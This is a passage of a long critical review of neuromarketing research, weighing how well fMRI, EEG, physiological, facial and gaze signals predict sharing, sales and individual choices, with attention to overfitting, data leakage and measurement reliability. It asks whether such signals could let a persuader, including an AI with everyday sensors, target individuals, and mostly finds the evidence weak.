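The experiment with news articles is one of the best tests of overfitting in this field, because Chan and colleagues built three models on data from 80 articles and publicly registered them before collecting data on 96 new articles to test them. One model used nine brain maps chosen for their links to mental processes such as valuing things or thinking about oneself. Another used 5,137 voxels, the tiny cubes that make up a brain image, chosen because their activity tracked people's wish to read the old articles. The third combined both scores with self-report, meaning how much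 each volunteer wanted to read the full article.

The table gives standardised coefficients: how far sharing rises, in standard deviations, when the score rises by one standard deviation.

| Score | Old articles | New articles |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 0.186 | 0.081 |
| Nine-region model | 0.135 | 0.081 |
| 5,137-voxel model | 0.802 | 0.012 |
| All three combined | 0.584 | 0.075 |

The voxel model predicted sharing very accurately for the old articles but was useless for new ones, and adding it to the nine-region model made predictions slightly worse. Chan and colleagues accept that overfitting could be the reason, but say the signals in the nine regions may also be more robust. If the team had tested only the old articles, it could have reported that brain scans predict what people will share with high accuracy. Several studies in the previous section did only the equivalent of that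 first test.

The nine-region model lost 40% of its strength, but some of that loss probably didn't come from overfitting. Self-report involves no fitted model, yet it lost more than half of its strength, so the new articles or the new readers must have made prediction harder.

The brain score also improved predictions beyond self-report alone. When the team averaged the data for each article, self-report explained about 9% of the variation in sharing, and adding the brain score raised this to 16%. That is a respectable gain for a model applied without refitting to new people and new articles, and it is more believable than the much larger gain in the television study.

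Most of the scanner's advantage came from the Dutch volunteers. Their stated wish to read an article correlated with sharing at only 0.16, which could easily be chance, while their brain scores correlated at 0.25. Among the Americans, self-report was the better predictor, at 0.39 compared with 0.27 for the brain score. Dutch students' stated interest in American news is, unsurprisingly, a poor guide to what gets shared on Facebook. The brain score may have been less sensitive to nationality because, as the team argues, it reflects more universal reactions.

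Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025), in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, found a similar pattern in two experiments on internet markets. The accuracy of forecasts from people's choices depended on how representative the sample was, whereas forecasts from brain activity remained significant either way. If this holds up, scans are most useful to someone who can't question a representative sample. A large advertiser can usually question one for less than a scan costs.

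Another replication had more mixed results. In *Brain Activity Foreshadows Stock Price Dynamics* (2021), Stallen, Borg and Knutson scanned 34 people as they looked at stock prices. Activity in the nucleus accumbens forecast whether a price would rise or fall, and activity in the anterior insula forecast when its direction would change. The team then preregistered a second experiment with 39 new people and different stocks. Insula activity again forecast changes of direction, even where the volunteers' choices and standard stock indicators did not. In their summary, the team does not report replicating the result for the accumbens, the part of the ventral striatum that much of neuroforecasting relies on.

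Some of these findings replicate, usually with smaller effects, but the replications come from a fairly small group of researchers. Scholz, Chan and Falk led both the mega-analysis and the news experiment, and Genevsky and Knutson also contributed to the mega-analysis. The German supermarket study came from a different group, and in it the early ventral striatum response predicted in the wrong direction. The evidence would be more convincing if an unconnected laboratory tested someone else's finished model on messages the laboratory had chosen.

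Scholz, Chan and Falk claim less for their work than some of the coverage does. They told Dolan that their findings are a first step towards experiments and that a brain scanner "is not a 'mind-reading' tool". They can also fairly answer the objection that 0.22 is too small to matter, because the pool mixed videos with text, and clicks with survey answers, and every such mismatch adds noise that weakens the measured link. They have published their data and code, so sceptics can check whether other reasonable analysis choices give the same answer.

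### Could a better question find the same thing?

According to the three researchers, the mentalizing system held information that participants "didn't realize they were feeling or mention in their self-reports". This covers two different possibilities. Participants may have been unable to notice a reaction, in which case only an instrument could detect it, or they may have noticed it and not mentioned it, perhaps because nobody asked.

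The news experiment shows how easily that can happen. The volunteers said whether they wanted to read each article, but the outcome was how often people shared it. Someone may want to read about an embarrassing illness but not want to post the article where colleagues will see it. A question about sharing might have predicted sharing better, and adding the brain score would then have improved the prediction less.

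In *Neural Signals of Video Advertisement Liking* (2023), Chan, Boksem and colleagues came closer to testing this. They combined three sets of scans, including those from Venkatraman's television study, for a total of 113 people and 85 adverts. They interpreted the scans with Neurosynth, a database built from some 14,000 papers that records which brain locations tend to be reported in studies of topics such as memory or emotion. This let them score each viewer's scan by how closely it matched the pattern for each topic.

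This reduces the risk of reverse inference but doesn't remove it. As *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* points out, a scan that seems to show reward may fit mentalizing or personal memories just as well.

For 72 of the adverts, the team also had liking ratings from a separate group of 117 or 186 people. The scanned viewers' own average liking predicted these ratings very well, with a correlation of 0.83. The best brain signal, for social cognition (which includes mentalizing), had a correlation of 0.56. Signs of mental effort, such as handling numbers, were associated with adverts that people disliked.

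Liking ratings alone gave an adjusted R-squared of 0.680. Adding the brain signals for social cognition and emotion raised it to 0.707, a small but statistically significant gain. Even this gain may be an overestimate, because Chan and colleagues fitted and tested the model on the same adverts. They call their target "out-of-sample" liking because the raters were different people, but this was not an out-of-sample test in the sense used here.

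Predicting from the ratings was easy here because one group's liking was used to predict another's. Sales would have been harder to predict. Still, when a survey measures exactly what you want to predict, brain scans add very little.

The team then tested whether a survey question could capture the brain finding. It recruited 302 people in Britain, where few would have seen American adverts, and showed them the first ten seconds of Super Bowl commercials. The first 102 people saw clips of 20 commercials from 2019, and the other 200 each saw ten clips from a set of 50 commercials from 2023. Participants said how much they liked each clip. Many also said how far it had made them think about the characters' feelings and intentions, a plain-language version of mentalizing. The outcome was each full advert's score on *USA Today*'s Ad Meter, which comes from a national panel in the United States.

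Liking of the ten-second clips gave an adjusted R-squared of 0.200, and adding the question about characters raised it to 0.243. With both in the model, the question about characters was the stronger predictor. A question about emotional reactions helped less, and its contribution could have been due to chance.

The scan and the extra question seem to have helped by similar amounts. In the scanning study, liking ratings left 32% of the variation unexplained, and the brain signals accounted for about 8% of that remainder. In the Super Bowl studies, liking left 80% unexplained, and the extra question accounted for about 5% of that remainder. The comparison is rough, because the adverts and outcomes differed and the British viewers saw only ten seconds of each advert. The scanning study needed hours of scanner time, whereas participants in the Super Bowl studies received £1.20 to £1.88 each.

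This result deserves the same suspicion as the brain results. A gain this large would occur by chance 3% of the time, the team had tried several questions, and it fitted the model to the same 70 adverts it was explaining. The link between social thinking and the Ad Meter score fell just short of significance in the first study, which had only 20 adverts, and became clear only in the second, which had 50.

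The scanner deserves some credit, because the team used its results to decide what to ask. But advertising researchers had been writing for years about viewers who become absorbed in a story and its characters, and they could have tried the question without a scan. Even when a scan is needed to find such a question, anyone can use the question afterwards without one, including a chatbot with no sensors.

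Chan and colleagues did not scan the British volunteers, so they could not check whether answers to the question carry the same information as the brain signal. To find out, someone would have to scan people watching a new set of adverts, ask them about both the characters and liking, and see whether the scan still improves the forecast once those answers are included.

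## Can these measures predict what one particular person will do?

Someone who wants to talk a particular pensioner out of his savings has to know how that man will react, and a signal that forecasts sales well may not predict that.

One person's brain response to an advert reflects the advert's broad appeal, the person's own tastes, and a lot of noise from the scanner and from wandering attention. Averaging over 30 viewers cancels most of the noise and most of the personal tastes, which a sales forecaster doesn't need to know. Someone trying to persuade one particular person needs to know that person's tastes, so he can't remove the noise by averaging over people.

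### Shopping in a scanner

In an early test of individual prediction, *Neural Predictors of Purchases* (2007), Knutson, Rick and colleagues scanned 26 people as they decided whether to buy DVDs, gadgets, books and Stanford University souvenirs. The 80 products had an average price of about $7. Shoppers saw each product for four seconds, then saw its price, and then chose whether to buy it. They made 3,909 decisions and bought about 30% of the time, so always predicting "no" would have been right about 70% of the time.

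The team measured activity in the nucleus accumbens, the medial prefrontal cortex and the insula. Shoppers were more likely to buy a product when the first two were more active, and less likely to when the insula was more active. They also rated how much they liked each product and said how much they would pay for it.

The table compares four models of these decisions. Pseudo-R-squared is a version of R-squared for yes-or-no outcomes. It is 0 for a model that uses only the overall purchase rate, and 1 for a model that gives 100% probability to the correct outcome of every decision. The last column converts it into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that the model gave to what the shopper actually did. Using only the overall purchase rate gives 54.8%.

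| Information in the model | Pseudo-R² | Typical probability given to the actual decision |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 0.081 | 57.5% |
| Price and brain activity | 0.106 | 58.4% |
| Price and self-report | 0.532 | 75.4% |
| Price, self-report and brain activity | 0.538 | 75.7% |

Every model also accounted for each shopper's general tendency to buy. Brain activity improved the prediction, and all three regions stayed statistically significant after the team added self-report. But with almost 4,000 decisions, even a tiny effect can be significant, and this one improved the prediction by about a third of a percentage point. Adding eight more brain regions did not improve the model.

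Self-report had one unfair advantage. *Neural mechanisms of credit card spending*, which used a version of the same task, reports that shoppers in this kind of experiment say what they would pay only after they leave the scanner. Someone who has just bought a DVD may name a higher price to be consistent. The gap between 58% and 75% is probably too wide for this to explain fully. The figures also describe how well each model fits the decisions it was built from, so all four models would do somewhat worse on new decisions.

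The brain data's small contribution to the predictions may have come partly from how popular each product was in general, rather than from individual shoppers' preferences. The shoppers bought a USB flash drive 71% of the time and a book called *Portrait of a University* 4% of the time. The models had a term for each shopper but none for each product, so a brain signal that only tracked popularity, which a persuader could learn from sales figures, would still have seemed to predict individual decisions.

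### Who changes after a health message?

Self-reports did less well in research on health messages. Emily Falk and her colleagues scanned people while they saw messages about sunscreen or smoking, then tracked their behaviour. Brosso, Sheeran and colleagues (2021) conclude from this line of work, in *Harnessing Neuroimaging to Reduce Socioeconomic Disparities in Chronic Disease*, that activity in the ventral striatum and medial prefrontal cortex can predict behaviour changes that self-reports miss. They add that it can predict an individual's change better than self-reports do, perhaps because people are unwilling or unable to say how persuasive they found a message.

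It makes sense that self-report would be weaker here than in the shop. A shopper who wants a DVD can have it a few seconds later, but a smoker who sincerely intends to quit still has to follow through, and people are bad at predicting whether they will.

These results are the most encouraging for anyone hoping to learn something about a person that the person can't report. They help identify which people will change after seeing a message, but a persuader wants to know which message will change a particular person. A smoker with a strong brain response may have been readier to quit already, and might have quit after any message, or none. To find out whether brain responses can show which message will work on someone, a researcher would have to show the same person several messages and check whether the one that produced the strongest response also worked best.

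### Why some EEG studies report 95% accuracy

Scanning is an unlikely tool for manipulating individuals, because the target has to lie still inside a machine that costs one to two million dollars. Hakim and Levy, in *A gateway to consumers' minds* (2018), put the price of an advanced EEG system at only about $50,000 and note that EEG is the neuromarketing industry's most common way of measuring brain activity. *Machine Learning-based EEG Applications and Markets* (2022) lists some high accuracy claims for EEG, including 96% for a system that predicted consumers' preferences and 87% for one that predicted whether people liked phone adverts.

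Hakim and Levy are more cautious. They write that questionnaires alone can explain much of the variation in consumers' choices, citing an EEG experiment of Hakim's and the television study by Venkatraman's team. They believe EEG can add to this, since no questionnaire will ever be perfect, but they want researchers to show that it does and to adopt the testing standards of computer science.

The testing standards matter because a model can easily get a very high score by accident, even in what looks like an out-of-sample test. If information about the answers in the test set leaks into the data used to fit the model, the model can score well without having learned anything useful.

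One leak occurs when the same people appear in both the training and test sets. EEG recordings differ between people in stable ways, so a model can learn to recognise who produced a recording. In medical research, the model can then label a recording correctly by recognising the patient, because all of a patient's recordings carry the same diagnosis. *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding* (2026) describes models whose accuracy fell from above 95% to about 60% when researchers tested them on new people. *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG* examined 63 papers that used EEG to identify clinical disorders and found that only 17 had clearly avoided this leak.

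In a study of likes and dislikes, recognising the person helps the model much less, because everyone likes some products and dislikes others. The model would learn only who is easily pleased. Other leaks are more worrying. EEG signals drift slowly as electrodes shift and people tire, so recordings made close together resemble each other. If a researcher cuts one viewing of an advert into ten pieces and shuffles them between the training and test sets, the model can match a test piece to training pieces from the same viewing, which all have the same answer.

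Information about the product can also leak between the training and test sets. Kilgallen and Pearlmutter (2024), in *Learning Exemplar Representations in Single-Trial EEG Category Decoding*, showed that when recordings of the same object appear in both sets, almost any algorithm can learn to recognise that object, even if the training labels give only its category. In a marketing study, a model might learn the pattern of brain activity that one popular phone produces and predict "like" whenever that pattern appears. This would not help it predict whether people would like a phone that was not in the training set.

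Training a model on data from the same person it will be tested on can be reasonable, since a persuader with access to someone's headset would use that person's earlier recordings. But the persuader would have to predict reactions to new messages on later days, so a fair test has to do the same. *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) recommends splitting one person's data by session or by block of recordings, never by shuffling individual trials, and not using the test data to choose any of the model's settings.

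### Does the 95% figure hold up?

*Consumer behavior analysis using EEG signals for neuromarketing application*, by Amin and colleagues (2020), reused recordings that another team had published in 2017, in which 25 people looked at 42 product images and labelled each one "like" or "dislike". The earlier team's method had an accuracy of 70%. Amin and colleagues reported 95% using a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of simple tests on the data. In *Predicting Consumer Behavior*, Kapoor Saraya (2025) repeated the 95% figure and praised the study's "superior" performance.

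Kapoor Saraya warns that a model built on 25 people may not work for others, but does not say whether Amin's team kept all the responses from one person, or to one image, in the same set when it divided the data. The description of the data is also confusing. According to the review, the analysis used 1,045 cases, the number of electrodes multiplied by five, which would require 209 electrodes. The original recordings covered 1,050 responses, so each case was probably one person's response to one image. If the team shuffled those cases at random, practically every person and every image would have ended up in both sets.

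The review's other results give more reason for doubt. Amin and colleagues tried several other models on the same recordings and got these results for the whole cortex.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | 95% |
| Support vector machine | 87% |
| Naive Bayes | 81% |
| Nearest neighbours | 78% |
| Discriminant analysis | 60% |
| Random forest | 60% |

The error rates for likes and dislikes imply that people liked about 44% of the images, so always guessing "dislike" would be right about 56% of the time. The random forest barely beat that overall and did worse in each of the four separate brain areas. This is very odd, because a random forest usually predicts new cases better than a single decision tree does. It combines the votes of many trees, so their individual mistakes tend to cancel out.

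A single decision tree with enough splits can memorise nearly every case in its training set. A score of 95% for the tree and 60% for the forest therefore suggests that the tree was tested on cases it had been trained on. There are other possible explanations, such as a badly configured forest, and nothing in the review proves that leakage occurred. But recognising people and popular images would probably not be enough to reach 95%, so any leak was probably cruder than that. The 95% figure is not reliable evidence that EEG can be used to predict what a stranger wants.

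Studies that train and test on different people tend to report more modest results. *Neuromarketing Solutions based on EEG Signal Analysis* took on the same task of sorting products into likes and dislikes, used a test designed to work for new users, and described its subject-by-subject results as "relatively low".

### Shared reactions and personal judgements

Genevsky and colleagues' 2025 study of internet markets proposed an explanation for why averaging a few dozen people's signals forecasts a market when one person's signal is so weak. On their account, a choice begins with a quick emotional reaction, which involves the nucleus accumbens and the insula. The medial prefrontal cortex then combines this reaction with other considerations, such as memories, plans and circumstances. Two people may both want a slice of cake, but one turns it down because of a diet.

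They express this as a simple equation. The value of an option to a person is

value = shared part + personal part,

where the shared part is the same for everyone and the personal part differs. The quick reaction reflects mostly the shared part, and the later evaluation brings in more of the personal part. A person's actual choice depends on both. A small group's choices will therefore contain personal quirks that don't apply to the public, while its early reactions may forecast the public's behaviour better.

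The team tested this in two experiments. In the first, it used scans of 32 people from its crowdfunding research and asked 2,956 people online to choose between pairs of the same 36 film projects. In the second, 33 people in a scanner watched 32 YouTube videos from the Discovery and Animal Planet channels, which they could skip after the first few seconds. Another 992 people online watched the first 15 seconds of each video and said whether they wanted to keep watching.

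The team then ranked the online participants by how closely they resembled the scanned volunteers in age, sex, education, employment and similar traits, and compared the most and least similar quarters. The table gives standardised coefficients for how well the volunteers' choices and their accumbens activity forecast each quarter's preferences.

| Forecast | From volunteers' choices | From accumbens activity |
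|---|---|---|
| Film projects, most similar quarter | 0.441 | 0.612 |
| Film projects, least similar quarter | 0.275 | 0.638 |
| Videos, most similar quarter | 0.065 | 0.473 |
| Videos, least similar quarter | −0.189 | 0.512 |

All four accumbens figures are statistically significant, but only the first of the choice figures is. With film projects, the volunteers' choices forecast the preferences of people like themselves but not of people unlike them, as the theory predicts. With videos, their choices failed even for people like themselves. The coefficient was worse still for people unlike them, but this isn't strong support for the theory, because the choices had no predictive value to begin with.

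The "markets" were also made up of online participants, whose preferences correlated only weakly with how the projects and videos had done in the real world (0.12 and 0.24, neither significant). So the experiments show that accumbens activity forecasts what other people say they prefer in a similar task, but not that it forecasts what they will fund or watch. Genevsky told Dolan (*Neuroforecasting*, 2025) that the findings are most relevant to decisions involving emotional reactions, and that the team had tested only two types of market.

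The result most relevant to manipulation is that activity in the medial prefrontal cortex predicted the volunteers' own choices from one trial to the next, but did not forecast the crowd's preferences in either experiment.

The team also measured how similar the volunteers' brain responses were. For the projects, it reports agreement of 0.441 in the accumbens and 0.273 in the medial prefrontal cortex. For the videos, the figures were 0.408 and 0.198. The higher agreement in the accumbens fits the theory, though the gap isn't large. These figures appear to describe the reliability of the whole group's average, since they match the usual formula for that. If so, they imply that any two people's responses would correlate at only about 0.02 to 0.03 in the accumbens and about 0.01 in the medial prefrontal cortex.

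So even the "shared" signal makes up only 2% or 3% of one person's response to one item. Averaging over 32 people raises it to about 45%, which explains how a small group can forecast a market when no single member could. When the team reran its analysis with fewer people, the accumbens forecast typically became significant only with 14 volunteers for the film projects and 23 for the videos.

### What a persuader would want to measure

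Neuromarketing's best-known successes come from measuring activity in the nucleus accumbens. If Genevsky and colleagues are right that these measurements work because they pick up a reaction everyone shares, we can learn little from those successes about manipulating individuals. A shared reaction can't help a persuader choose different messages for different people. The persuader could also learn about it by testing a message on a thousand strangers and watching what they do, and would never need to measure the target.

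Tailoring a message to one person requires knowing what is particular to that person, which shows up in what they choose and say. A persuader can often observe those choices and statements without a sensor. This is consistent with the shopping experiment, where shoppers' own ratings predicted their purchases far better than their brain activity did.

The two regions' roles overlap, however. In the shopping experiment, the accumbens also helped to predict individual purchases, even after the team allowed for how much each shopper liked the product. The medial prefrontal cortex was a somewhat stronger predictor, as the theory would suggest. The timing also fits the theory. According to *Neural mechanisms of credit card spending*, activity in the striatum predicts a purchase while the product and price are on the screen, but not by the time of the decision. Activity in the lower part of the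 medial prefrontal cortex predicts it from when the price appears through to the decision.

The brain region that best predicts a choice may also depend on what the person is choosing. In *Hippocampal blood oxygenation predicts choices about everyday consumer experiences*, Basavaraj, Reimann and colleagues (2025) used deep learning to predict choices from activity in the hippocampus, a region central to memory. For choices about money, the ventral striatum and insula are important predictors. Memories differ from person to person, so a signal from the hippocampus might well be more useful for tailoring persuasion to an individual. But it would be hard to record outside a scanner, because the hippocampus lies deep in the brain.

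### How noise limits a prediction about one person

About 97% of a person's accumbens response in the crowdfunding experiment was not shared with others. Much of that was presumably noise rather than personal taste, but the experiment can't separate the two because the volunteers saw each project only once. To separate them, researchers measure test-retest reliability by putting the same people through the same task twice and checking how well the two sets of responses agree. A reliability of 1 means the second measurement reproduces the first exactly, and 0 means the two are unrelated.

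Low reliability puts a ceiling on prediction, because a measure that can't predict itself can't predict anything else very well either. The correlation a researcher observes is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the measure × reliability of the outcome).

Suppose a brain measure has a reliability of 0.4 and the researcher records the outcome without error. Even if the underlying brain response completely determined the person's choice, the measurement would correlate with the choice at only 0.63. A researcher who used it to pick the more persuasive of two messages for that person would be right about 72% of the time, assuming the measurement and the outcome both follow a bell curve. If the true correlation between brain response and choice is 0.3, the observed correlation falls to 0.19, and the researcher would pick the better message about 56% of the time, compared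 with 50% by chance.

Better analysis can raise this limit only by making the measurement more reliable. An algorithm might do that by filtering out noise or combining signals from several brain regions, but it can't recover information that the recording never captured, so a more intelligent persuader using the same sensor would face the same limit.

Taking more measurements helps. Averaging four independent readings with a reliability of 0.4 gives a reliability of 0.73, which raises the maximum correlation from 0.63 to 0.85. A forecaster can get extra readings by scanning more people, but someone trying to persuade one person has to get them all from that person. Repeating the same message to get more readings doesn't work well, because people react differently to a joke or a threat the fourth time they hear it.

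The persuader could instead measure the same person's reactions to many messages and look for patterns, such as a stronger response to flattery than to warnings. Over months, this could average out a lot of noise. But it would work only for tastes that last that long, which are also the ones most likely to show in what the person says, clicks on and buys. A passing mood is harder to detect without these measurements, but it may end before the persuader has taken enough of them.

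## Do cheaper sensors outside the laboratory carry the same information?

An AI system will rarely have access to an fMRI scanner, but it may well have access to a webcam, watch, headset or earbuds. Together, these devices can record facial movement, gaze, pulse, skin conductance and sometimes EEG. When Venkatraman and colleagues added such signals to survey answers about 26 adverts, their sales forecast did not improve. However, they averaged each signal over a whole advert, and other teams have got more from the same instruments by tracking timing or recording many more people.

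### EEG

Some of the best evidence that EEG can improve on self-report comes from film trailers. In *Brain responses to movie trailers predict individual preferences for movies*, Boksem and Smidts (2015) recorded viewers' EEG and asked about their preferences. Beta waves (roughly 15 to 30 cycles per second) and gamma waves (30 to 50) helped predict viewers' preferences and the films' commercial success, even after the researchers allowed for what viewers said they preferred.

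Boksem and Smidts's study does test incremental validity, but they say only that EEG could "in principle" serve as a marker of commercial success. Gamma waves are also hard to record cleanly, because muscles in the face and scalp produce electrical activity at similar frequencies. Some of what looks like brain activity may come from a smile or a clenched jaw, which a camera could detect more cheaply.

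Another approach measures how similar the brain's response is from one viewer to the next, rather than how strong it is. Dmochowski, Bezdek and colleagues (2014), in *Audience preferences are predicted by temporal reliability of neural processing*, showed 20 Super Bowl adverts to 12 people wearing 64-electrode caps. They scored each advert by how closely the recordings matched, moment by moment, across every pair of viewers. The scores had a correlation of 0.81 with the ratings that an online panel of more than 7,000 people had given the adverts. The 12 viewers' own average ratings correlated almost as strongly with the panel's, at 0.77.

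The team did not combine the two predictors, but we can work out what would have happened from the correlations it reports. Similarity and the viewers' own ratings correlated at only 0.51, so each contained information that the other lacked. With two predictors,

R² = (*a*² + *b*² − 2*abc*) / (1 − *c*²),

where *a* and *b* are the predictors' correlations with the outcome and *c* is their correlation with each other. This gives an R-squared of 0.83, or 0.81 after adjustment. The viewers' ratings alone give an adjusted figure of 0.57.

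That is a very large gain, but only over a survey of 12 people. The outcome was also a set of ratings, so a company could have predicted it closely by asking a few hundred more people to rate the adverts. The correlation fell from 0.90 to 0.73 in the second batch of ten adverts and was less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to 0.95.

Dmochowski and colleagues also tested similarity against behaviour by recording 16 people as they watched the first episode of *The Walking Dead*. Similarity over the previous three minutes accounted for 36% of the minute-by-minute variation in the size of the original audience. This figure is uncertain because neighbouring minutes share most of the same three-minute window, so the 86 minutes amount to far fewer than 86 independent tests. Similarity during a scene also accounted for 16% of the variation in how often people tweeted about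 it, but the tweets included complaints as well as praise.

Later work supports the general idea. *Spatiotemporal consistency of neural responses to repeatedly presented video stimuli* (2023) found that commercials producing consistent EEG patterns over repeated viewings tended to be popular with a large audience. *Intersubject correlations in reward and mentalizing brain circuits separately predict persuasiveness* cites another team's finding that EEG similarity during film trailers predicted ticket sales better than behavioural measures from the same viewers.

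So EEG probably carries some information about what audiences will like. But a similarity score requires several people to watch the same thing, so it can't be computed for a message that a chatbot writes for one listener. The method also discards whatever is unique to each viewer, which may be why similarity predicted the panel's ratings much better than it predicted the 12 viewers' own ratings (0.51).

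*Single-trial visually evoked potentials predict both individual choice and market outcomes* (Veillette, Heald and colleagues, 2023) tests whether one person's EEG response to one picture can predict that person's choice and the market outcome. The researchers showed 91 Kickstarter film projects to 18 people, who could give $15 to a project or keep the money, and used EEG data from 16 of these participants. Each project's picture appeared two seconds before any text. The researchers trained a separate model for each moment in the first 0.8 seconds after the picture appeared and tested it on projects left out of its training data.

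The team scored its models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for guessing. The EEG predicted a person's own decision best about half a second after the picture appeared, with an AUC of 0.584. It predicted whether the project reached its Kickstarter target best at 0.23 seconds, with an AUC of 0.552. The participants' decisions predicted the Kickstarter outcome no better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.50, so in this study the EEG contained some information about the outcome that people's choices did not.

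These figures are the peaks of curves with dozens of points, so they somewhat overstate the model's performance. The same people appeared in the training and test data, so the study does not show that the model would work on someone new. The EEG may also have detected something simple about the pictures, such as whether they showed a face. Of the 91 projects, 36 came from Genevsky's research, and in one of his experiments projects with faces succeeded far more often than the others. Brains respond distinctively to faces within a fifth of a second. Veillette and colleagues checked for such an explanation by trying to predict success from an image-recognition model's description of each picture. They got an AUC of 0.49, about what chance would give, but 91 pictures are few for such a test.

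EEG from a single viewing is noisy. *EEG-World* (2026) presents a newer model that forecasts how a person's EEG will change while they watch video. In the stricter of its tests, which prevents the model from benefiting from slow changes in the recording, the model matched viewings to the right clip 5.5% of the time, 2.2 times the rate expected by chance. An EEG summary that barely shows which clip someone is watching is unlikely to show much about what they think of it.

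The wider literature is no more consistent. *A systematic review of the prediction of consumer preference using EEG measures* (Byrne, Bonfiglio and colleagues, 2022) covered 174 papers. Frontal asymmetry was the most reliable brain-wave measure, but like every other measure, it had mixed results.

### Pulse and skin conductance

In *The heart, brain, and body of marketing* (2022), Baldo, Viswanathan and colleagues at Temple University and the polling company Ipsos recorded several signals at once from 93 New Yorkers. The participants viewed 20 television adverts, 49 emotional images and 16 intense clips from films and YouTube, and after each one rated how strong and how pleasant their feelings were. The table gives correlations between the average signal and the average rating.

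| Material | Skin conductance and intensity | Skin conductance and pleasantness | Slower pulse and intensity | Slower pulse and pleasantness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.38 | −0.03 | 0.23 | −0.54 |
| Adverts | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Clips | 0.60 | −0.29 | 0.40 | −0.87 |

Skin conductance tracked the intensity of people's feelings about images, clips and adverts, but did not reliably track pleasantness for any of them. The pulse slowed more for unpleasant images and clips than for pleasant ones. For adverts, a slower pulse went with stronger feelings but did not indicate whether they were pleasant. The team's explanation is that none of the adverts was really unpleasant, which is true of most adverts. Frontal asymmetry tracked neither intensity nor pleasantness.

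Adverts that slowed the pulse were easier to recognise 50 minutes later. But participants' ratings of intensity predicted recognition about equally well, so measuring the pulse may have added little to asking people.

Ipsos had an effectiveness score for 15 of the adverts, based on brand recognition and purchase intent in a survey of other viewers. Ipsos reports that this score tracks differences in sales, but the study did not measure sales. Neither skin conductance nor the participants' ratings of intensity and pleasantness predicted the score. Pulse and frontal asymmetry each accounted for 21% of the variation in the score, and together for 33%. Because there were so few adverts, the adjusted figures are lower, at about 15% each and 22% together.

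Neither signal reached the usual 5% significance level on its own. The team describes the combined model as marginally better than either signal alone, with a p-value of 0.09, but the reported test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.16. The study also compared the sensors with a weak form of self-report. It asked participants how they felt, but its main comparison did not use questions about liking or buying, which are standard in market research.

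### Faces and gaze

Cameras are the sensor an AI system is most likely to have, and facial coding studies are much larger than EEG studies because people can take part at home. In *Predicting Ad Liking and Purchase Intent*, McDuff, El Kaliouby and colleagues (2015) recorded 1,223 people through their webcams as each watched ten adverts from a set of 170. Software from Affectiva, where El Kaliouby worked, scanned the recordings for smiles, raised eyebrows, disgust, and positive or negative expressions in general.

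The software found no expression in 83% of the frames that showed a viewer's face, and it found an expression in only 54.5% of the videos. But when averaged over about 72 viewers per advert, the expressions distinguished adverts with above-average liking from the rest with an AUC of 0.78. Adding the product category and country raised this to 0.84. Expressions alone identified adverts that increased people's intention to buy with an AUC of 0.76.

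But McDuff and colleagues took both outcomes from the same viewers' answers to a questionnaire. The study shows that a camera can partly replace a questionnaire, which is useful when researchers can't give viewers one. It can't show that a camera provides any information that a questionnaire wouldn't.

Sales data provide a better test. Mars, the maker of chocolate and pet food, gave several teams figures on how much its adverts raised purchases. *Behavioral cues help predict impact of advertising on future sales* (Szirtes, Orozco and colleagues, 2017) reports that McDuff compared facial coding with surveys on Mars sales data twice, with mixed results. In one analysis, facial coding beat surveys only after he left out the half of the adverts with average sales, and combining the two brought no significant gain. In the other, the predictions were about as good as chance across four product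 categories. After he dropped one category, facial coding and surveys were each moderately accurate, and the combination was significantly better than either. This is some evidence that facial coding adds predictive information to surveys, but the result depends on which adverts are in the sample.

Szirtes and colleagues, most of whom worked for the facial coding company Realeyes, then tested 147 Mars adverts on 18,793 people in six countries. Their model used head movement as well as smiles, surprise and disgust. It distinguished adverts with high sales effects from those with low ones with an AUC of 0.75 and an accuracy of 74%, compared with 53% for guesses based on the class proportions. When the team held out a whole product category or country, the model usually still worked, but its AUC fell to 0.61 for confectionery and 0.53 for Russia.

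Some of this accuracy may come from overfitting, because the team seems to have chosen its four signals using the sales data for all the adverts, including those it later used for testing. It also did not run its own survey to compare with the facial responses. The team tried measures like McDuff's, which had worked on a different set of Mars adverts, but on its own Mars adverts they predicted sales barely better than chance.

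In a 2019 review, Lisa Feldman Barrett and her colleagues concluded that facial expressions are an unreliable guide to emotion. People express anger or happiness differently depending on culture and situation, and a scowl may mean that someone is concentrating. Other researchers have long argued that some expressions are the same in every culture. *Advertisement effectiveness estimation* (2018), which used facial videos of Japanese viewers, cites several studies in support of that view, but also a large study of smiles that found cultural differences.

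Two odd results from the advertising studies support Barrett's doubts. Ipsos chose the 20 adverts in the study by Baldo and colleagues from a database of more than 800, picking the ten with the strongest positive facial responses and the ten with the strongest negative ones. Yet participants rated none of them as really unpleasant. In the study by Szirtes and colleagues, adverts that produced more disgust towards the end had better sales, with a correlation of 0.32, about the same as for smiles. Perhaps the software was detecting some other reaction that wrinkles the nose, such as laughter.

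A company with sales figures for hundreds of similar adverts doesn't need the right label, because it can learn from the data that "disgust" predicts higher sales. If a chatbot detects one person wrinkling his nose at one sentence, it has to interpret the movement correctly before it can choose the next sentence.

Another Mars study also recorded body measures. According to the Ehrenberg-Bass Institute's *Mars tests TV ads with neuro tools*, it tested more than 100 adverts for 20 brands on more than 1,000 participants. The Advertising Research Foundation (ARF) summarises it as showing that biometrics have potential but there is "no silver-bullet measure". The ARF advises advertisers to decide beforehand which response they want from an advert, such as laughter or attention. A reading that counts as success for one advert may mean little for another.

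Gaze gives some of the highest figures for any sensor. *Decoding Consumer Decision-Making in Digital Advertising Through Eye-Tracking and Physiological Signals* (2026) reports correlations of 0.62 to 0.80 between how long people look at an option and what they choose, for example in studies of wine labels. But people tend to look longer at whatever they are about to pick, so gaze may reveal a decision that is already under way, only moments before a click would. This could still help a shop that wants to offer a last-moment discount, but it is less useful for changing what someone believes about an election.

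### What the pooled estimates measure

Two meta-analyses from the summer of 2026 pool studies of these cheaper sensors. Pamfili, Karakoç and Ülker (2026), in *Neurophysiological Correlates of Consumer Responses*, screened 3,109 records and kept 22 studies that used EEG, eye tracking, skin conductance or a combination. The average effect was *d* = 0.47 in studies that compared groups, and the average correlation was about 0.33 in studies that reported correlations.

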